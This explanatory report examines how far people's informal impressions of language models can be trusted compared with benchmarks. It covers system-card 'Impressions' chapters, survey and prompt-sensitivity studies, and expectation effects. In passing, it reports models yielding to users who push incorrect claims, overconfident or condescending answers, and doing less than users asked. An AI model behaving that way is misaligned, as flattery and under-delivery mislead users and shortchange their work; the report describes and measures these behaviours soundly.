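# How reliable are human impressions of language models, compared with benchmarks?

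## What an informal impression of a language model is

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer written requests in writing. ChatGPT and Claude are products built around such models. Developers replace the models every few months, and heavy users describe how one version differs from the last. They say it has become warmer, or lazy, or more opinionated, or "slightly off" in a way they find hard to pin down. An impression is a description of this kind, formed by using the model without a fixed protocol. The slang for forming one is "vibe check" or "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as one in which people adapt both their requests to the model and their standards for judging the answers.

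The main alternative to an informal impression is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks run and scored in the same way for every model, so that the score doesn't depend on anyone's feeling about the model. CharXiv Reasoning, for example, consists of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a long technical report published with the model, gives it a score of 86.1% on 1,000 of these questions, averaged over five runs. The company's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 61.5%. When an impression and a benchmark disagree, which one a user should believe depends partly on what each is a judgement of.

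### Versions and harnesses

"The model" usually refers to several things at once. Its core is the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the program turns a request into an answer. A version is a set of weights that a developer has released under a name, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The developer also saves intermediate states during training, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 calls "snapshots". The card also mentions a "helpful only" variant without safeguards. Staff who try a model before its release may therefore be using a snapshot or variant that the public never gets.

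People use a model's weights only through a harness, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message), the tools the model can call, any memory of earlier conversations, and settings such as how long the model may reason before it answers. The same weights behave differently in different harnesses. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 run Python code, Mythos Preview's CharXiv score rose from 86.1% to 93.2% and Opus 4.6's rose from 61.5% to 78.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from about 25 points to about 14. Two people who compared the models, one with tools and one without, could therefore, without either making a mistake, form quite different impressions of how large the improvement was.

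A model's behavior also changes with the harness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat site, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Anthropic did most of its alignment testing on Opus 5 itself, in various test set-ups, rather than on the finished apps. A complaint about the app and a reassuring test result for the model can therefore both be correct, since they concern different things.

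Users may also be mistaken about which model they are judging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights under two names. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. In the apps, if a request to Fable 5 triggers one of the new safeguards, such as those on biology or cybersecurity, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app notifies the user. Anyone who misses the notice will form an impression of Fable 5 from text that Opus 4.8 wrote.

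Language models normally pick each next word partly at random, so the same request can get a good answer one time and a poor one the next, even if the model has not changed.

### Elicitation, reliability and validity

Elicitation is the deliberate use of prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out a behaviour or a model's best performance. Casual users do little of it. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos Preview programmed best when they gave it an objective and left it to work for hours. Some who worked with it interactively found it too slow and got less value from it. Their impression was accurate for the way they used the model, but it was weak evidence of what the model could do.

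Reliability is how far a judgement stays the same when someone repeats it with other prompts, samples or judges. Validity is how far a judgement or score measures what it is meant to measure. A judgement can be reliable without being valid. Anthropic asked several running copies of Mythos Preview to summarise what staff had written about the model on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, and the copies gave consistent answers, which makes the result reliable. But Anthropic adds that the model is prone to "overly crisp stories" which can overlook nuance, and several copies with this weakness will agree on the same oversimplification. The distinction also applies to benchmarks. Averaging over five runs makes a CharXiv score steadier, but it cannot show that answering exam-like questions about charts is the same skill as helping a scientist to read one.

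### Who forms impressions, and how

Some impressions come from a laboratory's own staff, who spot-check a model before release. OpenAI's staff ran such "vibe checks" on GPT-4o, for a time the main model behind ChatGPT. Anthropic collects similar impressions from pilot use. Its staff noticed that Opus 5 made overconfident claims and then retracted them theatrically, sometimes switched languages mid-answer, and could sound condescending, "especially in earlier snapshots". Staff know the previous versions well and see the new one before anyone else, but they also know which model they are using and that their employer built it.

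Launch reviews appear within days of a release, so reviewers have to reach a verdict quickly. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz) judged the model the best available and recommended it for daily use on the second day of his coverage, while he was "still taking it all in". He may well have been right, but readers cannot tell how many tasks such a verdict is based on. The terms used in these reviews can also be hard to test. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that most tasks do not need "big model smell". Regular readers probably know what he means, but it would be hard to write a scoring rule for it.

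Users' complaints are shorter and angrier. Itzhak and colleagues, in their catalogue of the ways people judge models, list typical phrases such as "it kept insisting", "would not do what I asked" and "sometimes it works". Outside companies and individuals who piloted Opus 5 told Anthropic that it did less than they asked and didn't investigate requests enough, which is a more careful way of making the common complaint that a model is lazy. People mostly post when something has gone wrong, so complaints are a reasonable sign that a problem exists but a bad measure of how common it is.

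Some people spend months with a model and write long accounts that describe it more than they rate it. These accounts can capture behaviour that takes a while to appear. For example, Anthropic's staff studied what Mythos Preview did when a user typed only "hi", over and over. For roughly seven turns it acknowledged the pattern with some confusion. After that it typically invented a serial story and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, often towards a climax at a round number. But each writer sees mostly what their own habits of conversation bring out, so even a thousand hours with a model is a narrow sample of the ways people use it.

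### The "Impressions" chapter on Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave staff impressions their own chapter in a system card for the first time. The company had decided against a general release of the model, Mythos Preview, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had offered it only to partners who maintain important software. The public therefore couldn't learn what the model was like as it normally does, by talking to it and sharing notable outputs. Anthropic instead provided observations from people in various roles across the company, in a chapter it called experimental.

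Part of it is second-hand, since one section is the model's own summary of what staff had said about it on Slack, edited by Anthropic. According to this summary, Mythos Preview behaves like a collaborator that questions how a problem is framed and volunteers ideas. It holds to its positions, sometimes to the point of overconfidence, and users frequently called it the least sycophantic model they had worked with, meaning the least inclined to tell people what they want to hear. It writes densely and assumes that the reader shares its context. Staff also noticed that it looks for places to end a conversation earlier than the user expects.

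Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. For the habit of wrapping up, Anthropic has something like a count. It connected pairs of copies of the model for 30 turns, 200 times, and 55% of the conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about the copies' own inability to conclude. This small measurement followed a fixed protocol, so it is not strictly an impression, although it appears in the same chapter. It only partly supports the claim, because the copies were talking to each other, not helping a person. The claim that the model stands its ground gained some support three months later, when Anthropic tested how often models give way to a user who pushes something they know to be incorrect. Opus 5 gave way more often than Mythos Preview but less often than nearly all other recent models. The staff agreed that the writing was dense but disagreed about whether that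 was good: some found it fast to read, and others struggled to unpack it. The chapter has no count that would settle whether the model is a "collaborator", and it is not obvious what one would count.

Anthropic asks readers to take the observations as "illustrative, rather than as evidence which weighs for or against the formal evaluations". It warns that even a confidently stated claim reflects a particular context and conversation partner and might not hold elsewhere. This advice is sensible, but Anthropic does not follow it strictly. Staff found the model's response to emotional messages warm and undefensive, and the company remarks that their view echoes a clinical psychiatrist's assessment elsewhere in the card. Such agreement is weak evidence, but it is still evidence, and the experience of many practised users should count for something. The warning is better read as meaning that the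 chapter can suggest what to test but cannot replace testing.

A correction to the chapter gives another reason to treat informal impressions with care. One day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation because it came from Opus 4.6. The cause may have been a filing error, but the people who chose the quotation worked with both models and had thought it characteristic enough of the new one to publish.

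Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.8 (May 2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), and Opus 5 (July) have no "Impressions" chapter, probably because the public could use Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 and form its own view. All three cards still have a short subsection on casual or informal reports from pilot use, as the Mythos Preview card did. It is part of the assessment of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compares these reports with its measurements. An automated audit detected a slightly more condescending tone, in line with what staff had said, but some of the other feedback did not match the trends Anthropic saw when it tried to quantify the same things.

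### How common the practice is

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers about how they try out models, and 82% said they had vibe-tested one. The usual methods were trying tasks from their own work (74%) and comparing the outputs of different models (65%). Only 39% said they typically run the same prompt again to see whether the answer stays the same. When testing new models, 10% used a consistent set of prompts, while about half improvised. When asked what matters most in an answer, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% fit with their own way of working.

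Of those who answered the question, 86% had at some point come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its reported scores suggested. The published figures are consistent with 38 people out of 44. The question asked whether this had ever happened, so one surprise in several years of daily use would count. On a separate question about how closely their impressions match published results in general, half of those who answered chose 5 or 6 on a scale of 7, and nobody chose 1. These answers suggest that few people in the group regard a mismatch as normal.

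The sample and the survey's wording also limit the findings. Itzhak and colleagues recruited through posts on X and Reddit aimed at a technical audience; 47% of the respondents were AI specialists, another 47% had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools every day. People who care about vibe-testing were more likely to volunteer for a survey with that name. The introduction described the study as concerning patterns "not captured by standard benchmarks", which invites respondents to report such patterns, and it defined vibe-testing broadly enough to include doing it unconsciously. The survey is decent evidence that technical enthusiasts vibe-test models and feel that benchmarks miss something. It cannot show whether the impression or the score was right when the two disagreed, because nobody checked the respondents' impressions against the models.

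### The case for each

People who rely on impressions want to know whether a model will help with their particular work, and an average over other people's tasks is the wrong measure of that. Two correct answers can differ in clarity, tone, handling of a vague request, and how easily they fit into what the user was already doing. In the survey, fit with one's workflow (61%) and style or personality (41%) topped the list of things that benchmarks fail to measure well. Itzhak and colleagues also found in an experiment that rewriting coding tasks for a particular kind of user could change which model came out ahead. Anthropic writes that anyone who regularly uses several models knows that each has a character, and that formal evaluations often have difficulty capturing its subtler sides.

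People who rely on benchmarks reply that it is hard to learn from a judgement nobody can repeat. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores them by the same rule, so a dull answer counts as much as a memorable one. Anyone who doubts the result can rerun the test or look for faulty questions. An impression seldom comes with a record of what the person tried, and even Itzhak and colleagues, who are sympathetic to vibe-testing, concede that it is often too ad hoc to reproduce at scale. On this view, a test that has become too easy should be replaced with a harder one. thezvi makes this complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he says that Anthropic's quantitative tests had become too easy for the model and that the company, as he reads it, went ahead "on the basis of vibes". He argues that either a model that passes every test for a property has that property, or the tests were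 not good enough.

### Three claims in one impression

A person who reports an impression of a language model may be claiming as many as three things: that something changed, what changed, and why. This report calls them detection, description and explanation, though these are not standard terms in the field. The distinction is useful because each claim can be right while another is wrong, and each calls for different evidence. Much of this dispute treats an impression as a single thing to accept or reject.

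One of Anthropic's observations about Mythos Preview contains a detection, a description and an explanation. The model can hand parts of a job to subagents, other AI agents that work under its direction, and staff sometimes felt that it was "disrespectful" to these subagents. The detection is that its instructions to them were noticeably different from what staff were used to. Someone could test this by mixing its instructions with those of an earlier model and asking whether readers can tell them apart. The description is "disrespectful", and a test would be whether several readers, working separately, would choose that word or whether some would say "brief". The explanation is only a guess by Anthropic that curt commands may simply be a more efficient way of communicating with a subagent. The instructions would still be curt if this guess were wrong, and testing it would require varying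 the wording and comparing the work that comes back.

Ordinary users have the least evidence when they try to explain a model's behavior. Suppose a biologist finds Fable 5 weaker on her biology questions than on everything else, and concludes that Anthropic trained it badly in biology. She has detected a real difference and described the answers fairly. But her explanation is wrong if a safeguard sent those questions to Opus 4.8. She would need to know which model wrote the answers to discover this, because rereading them would not reveal it.

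## How the number and choice of prompts shape a verdict

A model chooses its words partly at random, so each answer a person reads is one of many it could have given. Someone who judges a model from a handful of conversations is relying on a small sample, and small samples mislead even careful people in statistically predictable ways. The choice of questions can also decide the verdict, even when the answers don't vary by chance.

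### Chance in small tests

Suppose that a model switches languages in the middle of an answer in 2% of conversations. A person who holds 20 separate conversations with it has about a 33% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰), and would need 149 conversations for a 95% chance. After 20 conversations each, users will honestly disagree about whether the model does this, with about two in three reporting that it never does.

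A user who tries a small number of prompts can also see a difference between two versions that behave the same. If the old and new versions both switch languages in 2% of conversations, and she tries each version 20 times, there is a 22% chance that she sees no switch from the old one and at least one from the new one. She will conclude that the update introduced a fault. She is equally likely to see the switch only in the old version and conclude that the update fixed it.

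Chance also distorts comparisons between two models. Suppose that model A gives the better answer 60% of the time across all the requests a user might make. In a five-prompt test, A will win two prompts or fewer, and so lose, 32% of the time. Two people who each run such a test will reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. With 25 prompts, A will still lose 15% of the time.

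Statisticians choose the size of such a test by fixing two error rates. A common choice is a test that finds a difference between two equal models no more than 5% of the time, and that detects a real difference 80% of the time (its "power"). To tell a 60% win rate from 50%, the number of comparisons is then

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the two error rates. The margin between the models sits in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the work: a 55% win rate takes about 783 comparisons, while a 70% win rate takes about 47. Hardly anyone makes 194 comparisons before posting an opinion. But a model that wins 90% of comparisons loses a five-prompt test less than 1% of the time, so a quick verdict is fairly trustworthy when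 one model is much better than the other, and nearly worthless when they are close.

Real models do vary this much from one attempt to the next. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions (the GPQA Diamond benchmark), 100 times each. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero, so the answers should have been about as steady as they can be. GPT-4o's pass rate was still about 18 percentage points lower when all 100 answers had to be right than when only a majority did. On roughly 35 questions, then, the model was usually right but sometimes wrong, and a person who asked once could have come away with either impression. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and doesn't reason at length before it answers, so a newer model's figure may well differ.

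### Striking outputs and missing denominators

People seldom post unremarkable answers. Suppose a fault occurs in 0.2% of conversations, and 1,000 people hold 20 conversations each. About 39 of them will see it. If those 39 post screenshots and the other 961 post nothing, a reader who doesn't know that there were 20,000 conversations will find dozens of true, independent accounts of the fault and reasonably infer that it is common. A model with ten times as many users would produce about ten times as many screenshots at the same error rate, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to which of two models is worse.

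Admiring posts have the same problem. Someone who generates 20 poems and posts the best one is sharing a poem better than about 95% of what the model writes. Readers who then try the model get ordinary poems, and some will suspect the developer has made the model worse since the post.

Reporting "three times in 40 tries" tells readers far more than reporting "it keeps doing this", and it takes almost no extra effort.

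### Wording and format

Testing one wording many times does not show how a model responds to another. Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's output or score when someone rewords, reformats or reframes a request. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. In prompts with a few worked examples, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. How well a format suited one model only weakly predicted how well it suited another, so giving every model the same arbitrary format may favour one of them by accident.

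*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) studied how paraphrasing an instruction affects models' results. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this line of work, the study evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that a paraphrase could change both the models' scores and their ranking. The 2026 paper also cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored only 9% with the worst one.

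Large effects on single questions can cancel out in an average. Meincke and colleagues ran their 198 questions with the opening "Please answer the following question" and again with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one opening on one question, and 63 points more often with the other opening on another question. The researchers didn't correct for having tested many questions at once, but differences this large over 100 attempts are very unlikely to be chance. Over the whole set, the two openings gave no clear difference for GPT-4o at any of the three pass marks. A user who tried both openings on a single question could therefore find strong evidence that politeness helps or hurts on that question, and wrongly conclude that it does so in general.

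### How much sensitivity remains, and how much is in the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies typically scored answers rigidly. Some accepted an answer only in one expected form, so a model that wrote "the second option" instead of "(B)" could be marked wrong. Others ignored what the model wrote and checked which of the listed options it rated as most probable.

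Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the answers with conventional methods where these existed, and also had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The largest contrast between the two kinds of scoring came from Gemma-2, a small Google model, on the ARC-Challenge science questions. Under conventional scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the language model's scoring, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models tested also became much steadier. The average correlation between rankings under different templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

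These results undercut the most dramatic figures, but they don't show that wording is harmless. On the difficult GPQA Diamond questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the mark was the same every time, which the researchers took as a sign of stability. On GPQA Diamond, where the answers came from Gemma-2, the share was 52%. On the other 48%, the model's answer was marked right under some templates and wrong under others.

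A person who reads an answer understands that "the second option" means B, so this scoring error doesn't affect human impressions. The figures from 2023 and 2024 therefore overstate how much a change of wording should affect those impressions. Any sensitivity to wording that remains when answers are scored fairly does affect people.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitive newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, are to changes in common benchmark questions that leave the right answer the same. For each kind of change, the table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with the most harmful variant, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

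| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Padding with special characters | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

An ordinary mistake in a prompt lowers scores less than these figures suggest, since each figure describes the worst of several variants. Typos alone lowered Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about two points. GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning before its answers and would probably do better with more. But step-by-step reasoning helped Opus 4.5 only a little, reducing its average drop from 2.8 points to 2.4 on the word-level changes that lowered scores most.

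Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in a model's results into two parts. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

total variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

A question adds to the second part only if the model gets it right in some versions and wrong in others; otherwise it adds only to the first. The model's "brittleness" is the second part's share of the total. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The commercial models also varied less overall. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so their estimate of brittleness includes some sampling luck, and they rightly call it an upper bound.

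They found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but the ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbours with nearly equal scores swap places. The average correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below about 0.63, and for the mildest alterations it was around 0.9 or higher. Leaderboard readers should distrust small gaps, but they don't have to assume the order is arbitrary.

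Several other results from 2026 suggest that sensitivity to mere rewording has shrunk but not disappeared. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how small changes to a prompt alter the combined influence of its parts on the output. Across 50 open models, sensitivity was lower in larger models and in models with further training on example answers. Including worked examples in the prompt also reduced it. These results are compatible with what Sclar and colleagues found, since sensitivity can fall and still be substantial.

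Most of this work concerns right and wrong answers, but impressions are often about behaviour. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives models small dilemmas, such as rain starting to fall on both an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat, and records what they prioritise. A language model rewrote the prompts, and four models answered 262 of the rewrites four times each. Their choices showed no statistically reliable shift from those they made on the original prompts. The paper claims this only for the rewrites it tested.

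The reassuring results all rely on paraphrases written by language models, which is a weakness. Romanou and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, suggest that this may make a question easier by tidying its language. People who type quickly on a phone produce the misspellings and stray spaces that the table shows to harm performance, so two users may get answers of different quality from the same model partly because one types more carefully.

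### System prompts, languages and long conversations

Part of a prompt, usually an app's system prompt, is hidden from the person writing the rest. The effect of a system prompt can be hard to separate from noise. *Scientific Agents* (2026) used 280 exam questions to test system prompts that give a model the profile of a particular profession. In three runs, the profile changed accuracy by +1.8, 0.0 and +0.4 percentage points compared with the baseline. A tester who did only one run could have reported a modest improvement or none at all.

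A model receives the earlier turns of a conversation along with the latest request, so two users who type the same tenth question after different conversations are sending different prompts. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that later models no longer need carefully crafted examples but may remain sensitive to the structure of turns, the requested output format and the available tools. Some behaviour appears only in long conversations. Anthropic's staff had to type "hi" about seven times before Mythos Preview began its serial stories, so a tester who always stops after five turns would miss them.

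The language of the request is another choice, and *Brittlebench* doesn't translate the prompts it alters. A user who writes in Polish therefore can't learn from its figures how far an English speaker's impression applies to her.

Posting the prompt with the impression helps readers check it, but is often not enough. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for the use of prompts in software work, notes that a reported prompt may not reproduce a result if the system prompt, conversation history, model version or temperature is missing. Retrieved documents and hidden tool calls can matter too. Few users could supply all of this.

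### An experiment with prompts rewritten for particular users

Real users differ in what they ask for as well as in their spelling. Itzhak and colleagues tested how this affects comparisons between models. They first collected 40 public reports of people comparing models, from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, and listed how these people varied their tests. Some gave background about their work, while others set tight constraints or left a request vague on purpose to see what the model would do. The researchers then imitated this practice with an automated procedure for coding tasks.

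The researchers wrote four user profiles: a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer. Each profile has a short description and a weight from 1 to 5 for each of seven qualities of an answer. The beginner is an undergraduate who knows little Python, wants clear, well-explained code, and weights clarity at 5 and fit with an existing workflow at 2. The advanced developer wants efficient code with little guidance, and weights clarity at 3 and workflow fit at 5.

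GPT-5.1 then rewrote coding problems from two standard benchmarks for each profile. One original problem asks in a single sentence for a Python function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit (binary digit). The beginner's version is a long paragraph that asks for readable code to paste into a notebook cell by cell, an explanation before each block, a recap, and a few small experiments to try. The advanced developer's version asks for the final code and a very brief note, with no commentary. As a control, the researchers also made neutral paraphrases of every problem, for example by adding "Perform the following task:". If the controls changed the verdict as much as the personalised versions did, ordinary prompt sensitivity could by itself explain the result.

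Two models answered each version, and LLM judges (language models that rate other models' output) compared the two answers from the profile's point of view. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise the judge chose the better answer on each of the seven qualities, and the profile's weights determined the overall winner.

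The table gives the share of comparisons on the first benchmark that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model from the same company.

| Profile | Original prompts | Neutral paraphrases | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The beginner's preferred model changed when the prompts were reworded to ask for what she wanted. That rewording moved GPT-5.1's share by 74 points, compared with three points for neutral rewording. Itzhak and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 tends to give concise solutions by default, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B writes long, tutor-like answers. A beginner who types the bare question therefore gets an explanation only from GPT-OSS-20B. If she asks for an explanation, GPT-5.1 gives one too and is usually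 preferred.

The judges also disagree because they apply different standards for different readers. In the original prompts column, all four profiles start from the same questions, yet GPT-5.1's share ranges from 1% to 91%. With personalised prompts, the range narrows to between 43% and 77%. Much of the apparent disagreement between beginners and experts over which model is better therefore came from prompts that didn't specify who was asking.

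Style also decided most of these comparisons. When the researchers counted a tie whenever both answers passed the tests, 94% of the beginner's comparisons on the original prompts were ties, and 86% on the personalised ones. A benchmark that recorded only whether the code works would have accurately scored the two models as almost equal, but that score would have given the beginner very little help in choosing between them.

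Results for other pairs of models shifted less evenly. GPT-5.1's share against the older GPT-4o rose from 9% to 94% for the beginner but fell from 88% to 82% for the advanced developer. Between the closely related Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B, the beginner's preference stayed at 54%.

Personalised prompts are much longer than the originals, so length might have caused the shift. To check, the researchers added only one to three words to the originals, such as "simple" before "function". GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose from 3% to 16%, which is far below 77% but more than the neutral paraphrases achieved, even though most of those were longer. Profiles built from two real people shifted the results in the same direction, though on just 25 problems. For a beginner who posts on Reddit, the share rose from 4% to 68%.

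Some rewrites changed more than the framing. When Qwen3-32B did the rewriting instead, its version of the bit-comparison problem for the advanced developer required a response within 200 milliseconds on a particular processor, benchmarks against a naive version, and attention to several threads running at once, which few developers would ask for in so small a function. In a check on the main experiment, a strong model that solved an original problem also passed the original tests on the rewritten version 87% of the time. The researchers examined 20 of the failures by hand and found the task intact in all of them, so most rewrites probably did keep the core problem.

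### Whether people would have agreed with the judges

The reversals come from LLM judges, whose judgments may differ from people's. Itzhak and colleagues therefore asked six graduate students to compare pairs of answers from the point of view of the beginner or the advanced developer, without knowing which model wrote each answer. On the original prompts, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.80. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78.

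However, these were easy cases. The researchers removed pairs with very long answers or too little agreement among the LLM judges, which left 667 of 1,196 candidates, and then sampled 32 of those. Across the full experiment, the LLM judges agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.39). The human check supports the judges on short, clear-cut pairs but is much weaker evidence for the rest.

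On the personalised prompts, where the reversals occurred, the students agreed with one another only 40% of the time (kappa −0.17, slightly worse than chance). They agreed with the LLM judges 50% of the time, about what chance would give. The sample contained just eight such pairs. The students found the task exhausting and sometimes skimmed the longer answers. They also struggled to say whether an answer met requests they didn't share or fully understand, such as a demand for a particular analysis of the code's efficiency. Itzhak and colleagues call this part of the study inconclusive and accept that the shifts may partly reflect what the judges like.

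These results are open to suspicion because GPT-5.1 wrote the rewritten prompts, competed in the comparison, and served as one of the judges. When the researchers excluded judges that were also contestants, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner still rose from 7% to 72% with personalised prompts. For the advanced developer, however, its share on personalised prompts was now 40%, so the smaller model was preferred instead. When Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, GPT-5.1's share for the beginner rose from 4% to 40%, a large shift but not a reversal, though its rival, GPT-OSS-20B, was one of the two remaining judges. The experiment gives good evidence that asking for different things changes the verdict, but whether the preferred model flips for human beginners is still unknown.

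### What follows for a tester

Two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same two models because they asked different things, and both may be right about their own kind of request. Testers should therefore consider which prompts to use before worrying about how many. Someone who wants to know whether a model will help with her accounts should take prompts from last month's accounting, including the background and typing errors she would normally include, rather than puzzles from a stranger's review, which reflect the stranger's interests.

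More repeats can't make up for too few prompts. Imagine that model A wins 90% of comparisons on half of a user's requests and 30% on the other half, which makes 60% overall. With m different prompts and r repeats of each, the variance of the measured win rate is

(variance between prompts ÷ m) + (variance within a prompt ÷ (m × r)).

In this example, the variance between prompts is 0.09 and the average variance within a prompt is 0.15. Testing five prompts 40 times each gives 200 comparisons with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, while testing 200 different prompts once each reduces that error to about 3.5 points. The 200 comparisons on five prompts are only as precise as about 13 comparisons on separate prompts, so the figure of 194 comparisons applies to separate prompts drawn from the kind of work the tester cares about. Repeats are still useful for checking whether an odd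 answer to a particular prompt was a fluke.

It also helps to choose all the prompts before looking at any answers, because a tester who improvises tends to follow up whatever seemed striking and stop once the answer seems clear. A blogger with ten prompts can at least publish all ten, including the dull results. When two testers disagree, the easiest next step is to run each other's prompts. If each then sees what the other saw, they disagreed about which requests matter, and more testing won't settle that.

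## How expectations and knowing the model's name affect judgement

Two people who read the same answers to the same prompts can judge a model differently because they expected different things. Most users know which model they are testing, and many have already read the developer's announcement, benchmark scores or other people's posts. To measure the effect of expectations, researchers have people rate the same system under different descriptions and compare the ratings.

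### Early experiments with false descriptions

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) adapted the placebo test from medicine. They asked people to solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty, for instance by analysing their faces through a webcam. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed an AI would help them expected to do better. In the second, 100 people did puzzles with and without the supposed help, and afterwards they rated their performance higher with it. Error rates did not differ significantly in either experiment. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may be because good solvers expect to do well.

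Warning people may not be enough to cancel such beliefs. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), a later experiment with a fake AI, reports that participants expected the system to help them and worked better and faster with it, even when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance.

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) used working chatbots in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, the researchers told each of 310 people one of three things about a mental-health companion: that it cared about them, that it had no motives, or that it would try to deceive them. Each person then talked to it for about half an hour. Half of each group used the language model GPT-3 and half used ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Of the people told that the chatbot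 was caring, 88% believed it, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The first group also rated its advice higher.

People who thought the chatbot cared also wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive in return. Someone who expects a cold model and writes curtly to it may therefore get curt answers, and her report that it was cold would accurately describe her own conversation.

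Other people's reviews can raise or lower a person's own rating. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment by Michalco and colleagues in which players saw ratings of a video game before trying it. Good ratings raised the players' own ratings if the game met their expectations, but players who expected a good game rated a disappointing one even lower. Heavy launch publicity could similarly raise ratings of a strong model and lower ratings of a mediocre one.

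Novelty is harder to study because it fades while other things change. Kosch and colleagues also cite Rutten and Geerts's comparison of two touch devices, in which perceived novelty largely accounted for how attractive and pleasant people found the devices. If the same is true of language models, some users will feel that a model has got worse a few months after its release even though it hasn't changed. One rough check is to ask people who have just started using the model, provided they haven't already read the complaints about it. A real decline should disappoint them too, whereas fading novelty should affect only people who have used the model for months.

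### Swapping the names of language models

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, come closest to the situation of an ordinary user. They gave each of 162 people in the United States one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each person first saw a web page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw a page about the model they would actually use, a third saw one about a stronger model from the same company, and the rest saw one about a weaker model. Someone who read about GPT-5, for example, might be using GPT-3.5. Everyone then used their model to recreate a picture, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms.

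Before using the model, people who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and people who had read about a weaker one rated it at 4.79. Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group, was 0.66. If the ratings follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than someone from the second about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the description had no effect. For usefulness and ease of use, d was 0.43, or about 62%.

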